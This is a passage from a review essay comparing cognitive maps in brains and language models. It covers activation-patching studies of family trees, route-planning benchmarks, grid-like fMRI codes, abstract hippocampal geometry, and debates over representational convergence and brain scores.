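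When Lepori and colleagues listed each word's coordinates instead, some models scored above 75%, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty. The same words' activations also matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. The models seem to have carried little of the grid over to the new task.

### Splicing Eve into Alice's family

The walks don't specify what kind of relation connects two words. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, used relations that people commonly describe in words. A typical prompt was "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", followed by a question about how Carol is related to Alice. The researchers tested 11 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families, with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. The 14 settings covered family trees, orderings such as age, biological interactions and equivalence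 relations.

Models with more than about 10 billion parameters answered most questions reliably, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. These families can't have been in the training data, so the models must have inferred the unstated relation from the prompt.

To find out how the models represent a family, Qin and colleagues combined activations from two prompts. The control prompt described Alice, Beth and Carol, and the donor prompt read "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona". In every layer, the researchers replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve". Then they held the edited activations fixed and asked questions. The table shows what the model should answer under four accounts of how it stores the family.

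| What the activations contain | Eve's mother | Eve's daughter | Alice's granddaughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label on each daughter naming her mother | Daisy | Unknown | Unknown |
| The order of the words | Alice | Unknown | Unknown |
| Two separate mother-daughter pairs | Alice | Unknown | Unknown |
| One structure with three places, each linked to a name | Alice | Carol | Carol |

The models answered as the last account predicts. This is surprising because the second half of the control prompt still contained "Beth has daughter Carol", and no sentence linked Eve to Carol. The activation from "Eve" must have carried a code for the middle place in the family, which the two prompts shared. Shuffling the information about the tokens' positions in the text made little difference. The result held in all settings and models where the original task could be done.

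The splice shows that the code for a place doesn't depend on the name, but it doesn't show what the code consists of. A label as simple as "second person mentioned" would give the same answers, as long as the model also stored the links between the labels.

### Adding a name to a place

Qin and colleagues then asked how an activation combines a name n with a place s in the structure. The simplest possibility is addition:

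a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_place(s)

If this is right, the difference between a name's activations in two places should be the same for every name. The researchers estimated this difference from two prompts that put the same person in different places. They added it to the activation for one person in a new family and subtracted it from the activation for another. In most settings and models, the model answered as if the two people had swapped places.

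The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine also separates structure from content, but it has to combine them by multiplication because it adds all its memories together in one matrix. If it combined them by addition, "Alice plus first" and "Beth plus second" would have the same total as "Alice plus second" and "Beth plus first". A transformer avoids this ambiguity by keeping a separate activation for each token.

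### Links or coordinates

A model can store a family tree as a set of links or as positions in a common frame. Suppose it gives each person a generation number, with Alice at 0. A daughter's number is one lower than her mother's, so Alice's daughter Beth is at −1 and Beth's daughter Carol is at −2. Updating the number with each relation is path integration. The model could then tell from Carol's number alone that she is Alice's granddaughter. If it stored only the links, it would have to combine them when asked.

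To distinguish these possibilities, Qin and colleagues used a donor prompt, "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", that differed from the original only in its first relation. In the donor prompt, Beth is at 1 and Carol is at 0, which makes Carol Alice's sister. They copied the activations for the whole second relation, including "Carol", from this prompt into the original one. The model should then identify Carol as Alice's sister if those activations contained a running total, but still as her granddaughter if they contained only the link from Beth to Carol.

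The models mostly gave the answer expected from a system that relies on links between places. This makes them unlike the TEM-transformer, or a rat that finds its way home by path integration. In Whittington, McCaffary and colleagues' terms, these models have a name for each place and links between the names, but mostly lack a coordinate system.

There were exceptions, mostly in family trees. For some questions, the answers moved towards those implied by the donor prompt, and sometimes nearly matched them. The activations at relation words such as "has daughter" also depended on the relations before them. Some models may therefore keep a partial running total as well as the links. Qin and colleagues don't know why this affects only certain questions, but suggest the statistics of the training text may be responsible.

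### Planting a false memory

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model that works this way has to find Beth's place from her name, follow the link to her mother's place, and then find the name that belongs there. Attention could do this with two sets of key-value pairs. In one set, the keys contain names and the values contain places, and in the other set this is reversed.

Qin and colleagues tested this by averaging the information about names out of parts of the memory. The models could still answer when names remained only in the keys of the first half and the values of the second half, but not when this was reversed. The account predicts this result, because a model has to look up a place before it can look up the name that belongs there. The researchers then removed as much of the remaining name information as they could without affecting the answers, and found that a small number of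 key-value pairs, spread across many layers, were enough.

In the pairs that lead from Alice's place to her name, the researchers replaced the values with those for Daisy. The model still said that Alice's daughter was Beth, because finding Alice's place from her name uses different pairs. But it now said that Beth's mother was Daisy, so its two answers did not fit a single family tree.

These experiments provide stronger evidence of use than graph tracing does, because each edit changed particular answers as the researchers had predicted. But they cover only three people and two stated relations at a time, so they don't show whether the same mechanism works for large families or long routes. Qin and colleagues suggest that bigger models, and models that write out their reasoning, may do better because they have more capacity to search through the links.

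### Planning routes through rooms

Earlier models were weak at longer routes. In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) turned experiments on human planning into text. In one prompt, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which contains $10, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which contains $50, so the best choice is room 2. The prompt then changes two of the doors, so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. The best choice is now room 1, but to get this right, the model must combine the old route from the lobby with the new doors.

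The researchers tested eight language models on six graphs, with rooms, people or objects as the nodes. The table gives average scores for three of the models. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of one step | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Path of two steps | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Path of three steps | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| New plan after doors change | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
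| Shortcut | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Detour | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Some of these scores are less impressive than they look, because guessing between two rooms is right half the time. The models did worst on graphs made of tightly connected clusters. Asked for the shortest path to a neighbouring cluster, GPT-4 failed in all 30 runs at its least random setting. Models invented links, took needlessly long routes or went in loops, although they could list the correct links when asked. More than a fifth of GPT-4's four-step plans included an invented link.

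Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models had little or no ability to form cognitive maps and did well only where the prompt stated the route. But the models could list the links, which suggests the narrower conclusion that they couldn't reliably chain them together. A prompt that encouraged step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's score on one type of shortcut from 0.56 to 1.00, though such prompts didn't enable the models to solve the longer routes. The study had no human scores on the same text for comparison.

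How hard planning is also depends on how a model learns the graph. In the work of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, the network stores the graph's links in its weights. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that next-token training fails on similar graphs when the links are in the prompt instead. Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn against applying conclusions about learning from the prompt to learning in the weights, or the reverse.

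Lepori and colleagues gave their grid and line tasks to more recent models, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which all write out their reasoning before answering. After a text with 1,500 words or pairs of neighbours, some of these models could apply a rule to words on a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models scored close to 100% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. They often, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size when asked to describe the structure behind a walk. Hints about the structure also helped them apply the rule.

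Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. They also had to discover the grid from a walk, whereas CogEval describes the connections between rooms directly. Qin and colleagues used prompts closer to CogEval's and found that fairly small open models can now join two stated links. A fair test of progress since 2023 would give current models CogEval's clustered graphs with new names and count how many of their routes include links that don't exist.

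## Spaces of concepts in the hippocampus and in language models

A family tree consists of separate links, but many concepts vary along continuous scales, such as size for animals or brightness for colours. Any two such scales define a plane, and a brain with grid cells could represent positions on that plane as it represents positions on a floor. Brain scans provide indirect evidence that human brains do this. Recordings from single neurons have since revealed a simpler geometry in the human hippocampus, and researchers have looked for the same geometry in language models.

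### A plane of birds

Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016), in *Organizing Conceptual Knowledge in Humans with a Grid-like Code*, taught people to navigate a plane of bird drawings. Each point on the plane was a bird with a certain neck length and leg length, and participants learned which Christmas symbols went with a few of the birds. In the scanner, they watched a bird change shape for one second, imagined the change continuing in the same way for four more, and then chose the symbol that the bird would have reached. The ratio of leg growth to neck growth gives the direction of movement across the plane.

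The researchers used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. The signal rose and fell six times as the direction went through a full circle. This pattern appeared in regions very similar to those that respond when people navigate physical space, including the entorhinal cortex, and was consistent across sessions more than a week apart. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that the brain may use a hexagonal code for any knowledge that varies along two continuous dimensions.

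### How the six-fold analysis works

Each point in a brain scan covers far too many neurons to reveal the lattice of a single grid cell. In 2010 Doeller, Barry and Burgess got round this by testing for a consequence of the lattice while people explored a virtual arena. A hexagonal lattice has axes 60 degrees apart, and neighbouring grid cells share the same axes. If movement along an axis produces a slightly different overall signal from movement between axes, the signal for direction θ should be

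y(θ) = b + a cos(6(θ − φ))

where φ is the orientation of the lattice, a is the size of the effect and b is a constant. Nobody knows φ in advance, so the researchers first fit

y(θ) = b + β₁ cos 6θ + β₂ sin 6θ

to half of the data. The ratio of β₂ to β₁ gives φ, and they then test whether the effect appears at the same φ in the other half. Without this split the test would be worthless, because random noise always gives a positive a at some value of φ.

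Suppose neck length runs along the horizontal axis, leg length runs along the vertical axis, and φ is 15 degrees. The signal should then peak every 60 degrees, at 15, 75, 135 and so on, and be lowest halfway between peaks, at 45, 105 and so on. A bird whose legs grow almost four times as fast as its neck (75 degrees) should produce a stronger signal than one whose legs and neck grow at the same rate (45 degrees). Doeller and colleagues also tested for four-fold and eight-fold symmetry, which a hexagonal lattice shouldn't produce, and found no significant effect.

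*Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations* uses a version that doesn't require an estimate of φ. This version assumes that the signal is weaker when a direction repeats, and that directions 60 degrees apart count as repeats. The signal for a movement at 90 degrees should therefore be weaker after a movement at 30 degrees than after one at 0 degrees.

Even a clear six-fold signal is only indirect evidence for grid cells, because linking the two requires a further assumption. If the lattices of many grid cells are evenly shifted relative to one another, about the same number of cells is active at every position, so their total activity is the same in every direction of movement. Doeller and colleagues pointed to rat grid cells that also respond to the direction of movement and whose preferred directions line up with the lattice. These cells would raise the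 signal along the lattice's axes. Alternatively, movement along an axis may reactivate the same cells at short intervals and weaken their response, which would lower the signal. The standard analysis can't distinguish these explanations, because shifting φ by 30 degrees turns a dip into a peak.

### Other spaces, and doubts about the signal

The most direct evidence that these neurons also represent other quantities comes from animals. In 2017 Aronov and colleagues trained rats to hold down a lever while a sound changed in pitch and release it at a target frequency. As Pezzulo and colleagues describe, neurons that fire like place cells or grid cells during navigation also fired at one or several pitches. In 2021 Nieh and colleagues recorded from mice that ran down a virtual corridor and turned towards the side where they had seen more visual cues. Hippocampal neurons fired at particular combinations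 of position and accumulated evidence. Neither experiment shows a hexagonal code. The pitch experiment couldn't show six-fold symmetry, because pitch can only rise or fall.

Studies with two abstract dimensions mostly rely on the six-fold method. In 2019 Bao and colleagues reported a six-fold signal in people navigating mixtures of two odours. In 2020 Park, Miller and colleagues taught people how competent and how popular fictional entrepreneurs were. According to *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment*, the participants then had to use both attributes to choose business partners in the scanner. The entorhinal signal had six-fold symmetry over the plane of competence and popularity. Macaques also show a six-fold signal when they choose between rewards of different sizes and probabilities.

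Results like these have encouraged broad claims. *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* suggests that even recognising a series of images amounts to navigating a space of visual features. However, *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* (Kaya, Soltanipour and Treves, 2020) found no grid-like code for vowels, which vary along two dimensions that depend on how open the mouth is and where the tongue is. The study recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 22 Italian speakers as they listened to sounds that glided across this plane in 30 evenly spaced directions. The activity showed no dominant symmetry of any order, and seemed to follow the features that people use to tell vowels apart.

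This null result isn't decisive, because scalp electrodes are far from the entorhinal cortex and each glide lasted only a fifth of a second. The brain may also scale the plane differently from the experimenter. If a participant's brain gives leg length twice the weight that the experimenter does, lattice axes at 0, 60 and 120 degrees in the brain's plane would lie at 0, 41 and 139 degrees in the experimenter's, and a search for peaks every 60 degrees could miss them. But allowing for different scaling makes the theory harder to refute, since researchers can't measure the scaling independently of people's judgements.

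The signal's location also raises doubt. In Doeller and colleagues' study it was strongest in the right entorhinal cortex, but it also appeared in parietal, temporal and frontal regions, which Kaya and colleagues call surprising given what is known from rodents. In support of the signal, two later studies using other techniques, including electrodes inside patients' brains, found six-fold changes in the strength of brain rhythms.

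It is also unclear what the signal does. In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps*, Yu, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) gave people a task in which several target locations suddenly rotated together. People adapted quickly by using the targets' positions relative to one another. A grid-like signal in the parietal cortex rotated too, but it lagged behind their behaviour, so it probably didn't drive the fast adaptation.

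### A geometry that carries over between situations

In 2024 Courellis and colleagues avoided the six-fold method by recording from single neurons in people. *The shape of our thoughts*, the team's commentary, describes how 17 epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes learned whether to answer "left" or "right" to each of several images, and whether a correct answer earned 5 or 25 cents. The correct answer and the reward both depended on a hidden context that sometimes switched without warning. Someone who understands the task needs only one mistake to realise that the context has changed, and can then answer correctly for images that haven't appeared since the switch.

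The researchers wanted to know whether the brain represents the context separately from the image. Take two contexts, c = 1 or −1, and two images, s = 1 or −1. Apart from a constant, the activity of a group of neurons is a vector

h = cu + sv + csw

Here u is the effect of the context, v is the effect of the image, and w is an effect of their particular combination. For simplicity, assume that the three are at right angles. With the first image, the activity in the two contexts differs by 2(u + w), and with the second by 2(u − w). The cosine of the angle between these differences is

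(‖u‖² − ‖w‖²) / (‖u‖² + ‖w‖²)

This is the parallelism score. If it is positive, a linear decoder, or linear probe, trained to tell the contexts apart using only the first image also succeeds when tested on the second.

| Length of w relative to u | Contexts decodable for each image | Parallelism | Decoder tested on the other image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 1 | Correct |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.6 | Correct |
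| 1 | Yes | 0 | At chance |
| 2 | Yes | −0.6 | Reversed |

In the first row the four points form a rectangle, and researchers call the context code abstract because it is the same for both images. In the third row a decoder can still read the context for either image, but nothing it learns from one image carries over to the other. Ordinary decoding scores don't show the difference between these cases.

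The reversed case occurs in real brains. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* reports a decoder trained to tell from hippocampal activity whether a player in a video game was on the left or right of the screen. The decoder scored 0.73 on the position of the prey the player was chasing and 0.32 on the position of prey the player had not chosen. The second score is well below chance, so the code for the unchosen prey's position was reversed relative to the code for the player's.

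Courellis and colleagues recorded more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas. In sessions where patients could infer the switch, decoders for the context and for the images that were trained in some conditions also worked in others, but only in the hippocampus. The same geometry appeared whether patients had worked out the rules themselves or the researchers had explained them.

The restriction to the hippocampus doesn't match results from monkeys. An abstract from the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) reports this geometry in two prefrontal areas as well as the hippocampus. Those monkeys had trained extensively, which may explain the difference. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, neurons that were selective for context with one set of stimuli at the beginning of learning tended not to be selective for it with the other set. By the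 end of learning, a context decoder carried over robustly to a second set. The prefrontal cortex might therefore acquire the geometry more slowly than the hippocampus.

Abstract geometry doesn't require separate neurons for context and content, because rotating all the activity vectors together leaves every angle unchanged. However, *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (2026) does report separate neurons, in recordings from 16 patients who compared pictures according to different questions.

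### The same task in language models

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, turned the task into text. Each line of the prompt gave one of four made-up words, the correct response and its reward, as in "baf left $25". Every 15 to 32 lines, the hidden context switched, which reversed the correct response for all four words. They ran 30 sessions on each of 11 open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters.

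The crucial trial comes after the first mistake, when a different word appears for the first time since the switch. A model that relearns each word separately will get it wrong. Zeng and Wang classified a session as showing inference if accuracy on these trials was significantly above 50%. Only 16.2% of the open models' sessions met this standard, and larger models met it more often. In those sessions, accuracy rose from near zero on the first trial after a switch to about 80% on the crucial one, where people scored over 90%.

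Zeng and Wang regard these similar curves as evidence that people and models adapt in the same way, but a jump was bound to appear because they selected sessions for high accuracy on the trial where the curve jumps. People also showed inference in a larger share of sessions than models did, but this comparison isn't quite fair. Zeng and Wang excluded the 17 of 58 people whose overall accuracy was below 80%, while the models only had to beat chance on the trials just before each switch. Someone who relearned every word after a single mistake would make about four errors per block of 23 or 24 trials, for an accuracy of 83%, so the 80% cutoff probably removed many people who relearned more slowly.

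The researchers measured the geometry using activations from just before the model responded. The table shows how well a decoder could identify the word and the context. "Transfer" means testing a word decoder in the other context, or a context decoder on other words.

| Measure | Word, no inference | Word, inference | Context, no inference | Context, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.788 | 0.862 |
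| Transfer | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Parallelism | 0.954 | 0.966 | 0.407 | 0.495 |

The code for the word is almost perfectly abstract in both kinds of session. The code for the context is more abstract in sessions with inference, most clearly in the last third of the layers, where transfer rises from 0.814 to 0.916.

However, a context decoder transfers well above chance even in sessions without inference. Zeng and Wang tested transfer across combinations of response and reward, using activations from just before the word appears. The decoder scored about 0.90 in sessions without inference and 0.93 in sessions with it. The models therefore often had an abstract code for the context but failed to use it. In the hippocampus, the code for the context at this stage was abstract mainly when patients could infer the switch. Zeng and Wang suggest that the models differ from the hippocampus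 because the whole history is still in the prompt.

The differences between sessions may also partly reflect model size. Larger models showed inference more often and had more decodable contexts, and the statistical test shuffled sessions from all the models together. Comparing sessions within each model would show whether the geometry predicts success when size is held constant.

### Training the geometry directly

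Interventions avoid this problem because they compare each model with an altered version of itself. In one, Zeng and Wang trained the models to predict responses and rewards in new sessions with different made-up words. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, and the parallelism score for context rose from 0.48 to 0.64. So learning the task makes the geometry more regular, but this regularity could be a side effect of learning.

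The second intervention trained only the geometry, with no reward for predicting the next token. The researchers grouped activations by context, correct response and reward, and adjusted the models to make the differences between groups parallel, as in the first row of the table of geometries above. The share of sessions with inference still rose to 43.2%, and accuracy on the crucial trial rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Training the last third of the layers raised accuracy by 0.21 and the middle third by 0.17, but the first third by only 0.05, which was not significant.

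This is the study's best evidence that the geometry matters. But to form the groups, the researchers had to use each trial's true context and correct response, neither of which the model could get from the current line. The training may therefore have taught the models something about the answers as well as the geometry. Repeating it with shuffled context labels, or making only the context differences parallel, would help separate the two.

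### Colours, directions and categories

Much of the earlier work on concepts in language models examined how well they match human perception. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues compared models' representations of colour words with the positions of those colours in a space based on how different they look to people. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. In 2022 Patel and Pavlick tested whether models could connect such a space to something outside ordinary text. Given a few examples of what "left" meant on a small grid of characters, the largest GPT-3 model could often apply "right" correctly, while smaller models struggled.

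These results don't require anything like grid cells. Word statistics alone could place similar colours close together, as they do with months. Patel and Pavlick's test is harder, because the model has to fit a known set of relations to a new display, but it doesn't show which representation the model uses.

Categories such as "animal" and "mammal" have no natural scale. In 2024 Kiho Park and colleagues proposed that a language model represents each category as a vector, and that moving to a narrower category adds something at right angles to the broader one:

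v_animal · (v_mammal − v_animal) = 0

For example, if "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "mammal" could be (2, 1, 0) and "bird" (2, 0, 1). A model could then make a text more about mammals or more about birds without changing how much it is about animals. The researchers found approximately this arrangement in Gemma and Llama 3 for hundreds of categories.

Right angles are weak evidence on their own, though, because they are common in spaces with many dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If the vector for "animal" is roughly an average over animals, mammals could differ from that average in a random direction, and the difference would still be at nearly a right angle to the "animal" vector.

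### Looking for a lattice in a language model

None of these measures tests for a hexagonal code. In Zeng and Wang's study, a decoder could transfer between words even if no unit in the model fired in a lattice. A direct test would be easier in a language model than in a person, because researchers can record every unit and don't need the six-fold method. They could give the model descriptions of hundreds of birds with different neck and leg lengths, and plot each unit's activity against the two lengths.

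One reason to expect no lattice in an ordinary transformer's activations is that they can be negative, while the theories that derive hexagons from word-like statistics require non-negative activity. Models whose designers built in a grid code, such as the one in *Determinantal point process attention over grid cell code*, can show whether such a code helps with new problems, but not whether training on text would produce one.

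The hippocampus and language models also differ in how they hold many spaces at once. Participants learned the plane of birds for one experiment. *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* describes the proposal that the hippocampal system holds many such spaces and remaps between them, so that the same neurons can represent birds in one task and a room in another. A language model instead represents every concept in one space with thousands of dimensions, where colours, weekdays and animals can each take up a few directions.

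Language models can still form small spaces for a particular task, as the context code for made-up words shows. But they seem to add these to the spaces they already have, as when the ring of shuffled weekdays appeared alongside the usual circle.

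## Whether brains and language models arrive at the same representations

The human hippocampus and some language models both represent a hidden context in a way that carries over from one stimulus to another. Some researchers think such similarities arise because brains and networks learn about the same world. They have tested this idea by comparing networks with one another and with brain recordings from people reading or listening to speech.

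### Why representations might converge

The argument has three premises. Brains and networks get their data from the same world, so some of the same regularities appear in what a person sees, what a camera records and what people write. Both are under pressure to predict those data, and a representation that matches the structure of the world helps with many predictions. Neither can store every observation separately, so both do better with a compact, reusable representation. If few representations meet these demands, systems that learn well should end up with similar ones.

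There are reasons to doubt each premise. A rat samples the world by moving through it, while a language model is trained only on what people chose to write. The Manhattan networks trained on shortest paths almost always predicted legal turns without having a good map of the streets, so predicting well doesn't always require representing the world accurately. The networks that memorised graphs arranged the nodes geometrically even when they had enough capacity to store a lookup table, so limited capacity may not be the reason networks form maps.

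Huh, Cheung and colleagues made the best-known version of the argument in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They claim that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The images and text used to train the networks correspond to those shadows.

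Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. Each task a network has to perform rules out some representations, so a network with many tasks has fewer to choose from. A larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and they think this tendency strengthens with size. In their account, networks converge because they have plenty of capacity, and the preference for simplicity narrows the choice of representations, as scarcity might in a brain.

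They also prove convergence for an idealised world. Some networks learn by distinguishing observations that occurred close together from observations picked at random. At best, such a network gives observations a and b vectors whose dot product equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that both occur within a short time. If every event has exactly one image and one caption, these probabilities are the same for images as for captions, so both networks learn the same similarities. The formula is close to the co-occurrence measure that puts the months on a circle. For a pair that occurs together three times as often as chance, it gives log 3 ≈ 1.10, where Karkada and colleagues' measure gives 1.

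The proof makes the unrealistic assumption that images and text carry the same information. "A boat on a lake" describes countless photographs, and a belief in free speech is hard to photograph. Huh and colleagues accept this, and suggest that networks can agree only to the extent that their data share information.

### How far images and text agree

Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They ran the images through vision models and the captions through language models, then found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 out of ten by chance. They leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment.

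*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can score as more similar even when their representations are not more alike. Measures based on all the pairwise similarities give unrelated sets of vectors higher scores when the vectors have more dimensions. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, and networks with more layers have more pairs that could match well by chance. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 32-layer networks have 1,024.

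To correct for this, the researchers shuffled which caption went with which image, repeated the comparison, and counted only the similarity beyond what shuffling produced. Most of the convergence in global structure disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a collection of millions, it may be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same model of car for a language model. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the score for agreement between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data stayed stable as the collection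 grew, so a larger collection doesn't automatically lower the score. The score for images and text also stayed stable when the researchers always counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend towards better alignment levels off in recent language models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues partly restored the trend by using more informative captions. The correlation between language models' accuracy on a test of general knowledge and their alignment with a vision model was 0.46 for Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after the researchers cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. But they again used samples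 of 1,024 pairs, so their result doesn't answer the objection about finer structure.

A list of neighbours contains no distances, so agreement about neighbours does not show that two models have the same map. Two models could also agree about neighbouring cities because both group cities by country, an ambiguity that also affects the probes in Llama-2. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what representations converge to.

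### Seven tasks on one set of cities

With natural data, researchers can't vary the world, the task and the network separately. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Core Francisco Park (2026) varied them separately using the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Park trained small transformers on seven kinds of geometric question, such as the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, and whether two line segments cross. A typical training example was "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769". The examples identified cities only by code number and never included their coordinates.

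Networks that were each trained on a single task arranged the same cities very differently depending on the task. Training on distances produced thread-like shapes, training on angles produced a surface, and training on compass directions produced scattered clusters. Linear probes could recover the cities' coordinates from most of these networks, so a successful probe is weak evidence of a representation's overall shape.

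Training networks on two or three tasks instead of one made their representations more similar. Park measured this with centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when two networks place the cities in the same relative positions, apart from rotation and overall scale. In the later layers it averaged about 0.85, even for networks that had no tasks in common, and it was much lower for single-task networks. Because Park used one architecture throughout, the effects of network size that Gröger and colleagues found can't explain the increase. Better performance can't explain it either, because the single-task networks were also accurate, except on line crossings, which a network learned only alongside another task. When a network learned all seven tasks, a plot of its strongest components looked like a world map, even though no probe was used to find one.

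This is good evidence that a variety of tasks favours a shared representation, the first of Huh and colleagues' three causes. But all seven tasks were functions of the same coordinates, whereas much of what people write about cities has little to do with the cities' locations.

Park then added 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the Atlantic Ocean. After further training on angles involving these cities, the seven-task network could use them in the other tasks too, but after training on distances it could use them only for distances. Combining distances with a second task often gave worse results than training on the better of the two tasks alone. A probe fitted to the original cities also misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much when the training included distances.

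A network that learned about Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as any other region, so the ocean location wasn't the problem. Park suggests that training on distances makes the network store new cities in directions that the other tasks don't use. Two networks with similar maps can therefore differ in whether they add new information to those maps.

### Comparing a brain with a model

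Researchers commonly compare a model's activations with brain activity in two ways. The first is regression. In *Connecting concepts in the brain by mapping cortical representations of semantic relations*, 19 people listened to stories in a scanner. The researchers used Word2Vec to turn each word into 300 numbers, and modelled the response at each of 59,421 points in the brain as a weighted sum of those numbers. Researchers test such weights on recordings they didn't use for fitting, and often call the result a brain score. The method is like a linear probe, except that it predicts brain activity from the model.

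In the second method, researchers calculate the distance between every pair of words in the model and between the brain's responses to those words, then correlate the two sets of distances. *Abstract rule generalization for composing novel meaning recruits a frontoparietal control network* uses this method, and "long" is expected to be closer to "big" than to "sad".

The two methods can disagree. Suppose a model represents "long" as (1, 0), "big" as (2, 0) and "sad" as (1, 3). The response at one point in the brain is four times the first number, and the response at another point equals the second number. Regression predicts both responses perfectly, with weights of 4 and 1. The table shows the distances.

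| Pair of words | Distance in the model | Distance in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| long, big | 1 | 4 |
| long, sad | 3 | 3 |
| big, sad | 3.16 | 5 |

In the model, "long" is closer to "big" than to "sad", but in the brain it is closer to "sad". The correlation between the two columns is only 0.07. A model can therefore get a perfect brain score, which shows that it contains the information in the brain's responses, without sharing the brain's geometry.

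### What the brain scores measured

In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT2-XL had the highest brain score, and on one set it accounted for all the variance that wasn't noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher scores, which the researchers took as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language. Untrained transformers also scored surprisingly well, which suggested that the architecture itself might be somewhat brain-like.

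Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models predict brain activity because brains and successful networks have converged on universal representations. They selected sentences that different models represented similarly and sentences that the models represented differently. The models predicted brain responses better for the first group. This test is more specific than a single brain score, because a confound could explain the result only if it varied with how similarly the models represented the sentences. Simple properties, such as sentence length, could still vary in this way.

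In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) found much simpler explanations for the scores in Schrimpf and colleagues' study. That study had assigned individual sentences at random to fitting or testing, so both sets could contain sentences from the same passage. Brain activity changes slowly, so scans taken close together are similar whatever the person is reading. A model that gives neighbouring sentences similar vectors can therefore score higher.

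To measure the effect, they built a baseline that contained no language. It gave similar vectors to moments close together in the same passage and unrelated vectors to different passages. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with several ways of extracting GPT2-XL's activations and fitting the regression. With sentences still assigned at random, GPT2-XL didn't significantly outperform the baseline on any of the three sets of recordings. The baseline explained over 80% of what GPT2-XL explained in scans of people reading passages, over 50% in electrode recordings, and nearly all in scans of people listening to stories.

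When the researchers held out whole passages, sentences or stories for testing, the baseline's score fell to zero, while GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed significantly higher. In the 2024 study, sentence length, sentence position and fixed word vectors explained most of GPT2-XL's remaining score on the passages. Word meanings in context and sentence structure added a little. Sentence length and position alone explained all of the untrained network's score.

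The criticism has limits. Hadidi and colleagues stress that many studies test on held-out continuous stretches of data. Even in their own analysis, models that use context predicted brain activity better than fixed word vectors did. But GPT-style models no longer had a consistent advantage over models that read in both directions, which weakens the claim that next-word prediction makes a network especially brain-like.

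Electrode recordings also provide evidence of prediction in the brain. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, a word's vector predicted neural activity up to 800 milliseconds before people heard that word. The brain may have been anticipating the word, but neighbouring words are also related in meaning, so responses to earlier words could produce some of this effect.

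*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts from the Platonic hypothesis that, if brains share the ideal representation, models should match brains better when they are larger, are trained on more kinds of task, or handle images. Any test of this prediction needs the controls that Hadidi and colleagues used, because these models also differ from smaller ones in how they encode length and position.

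### Hippocampal neurons during speech

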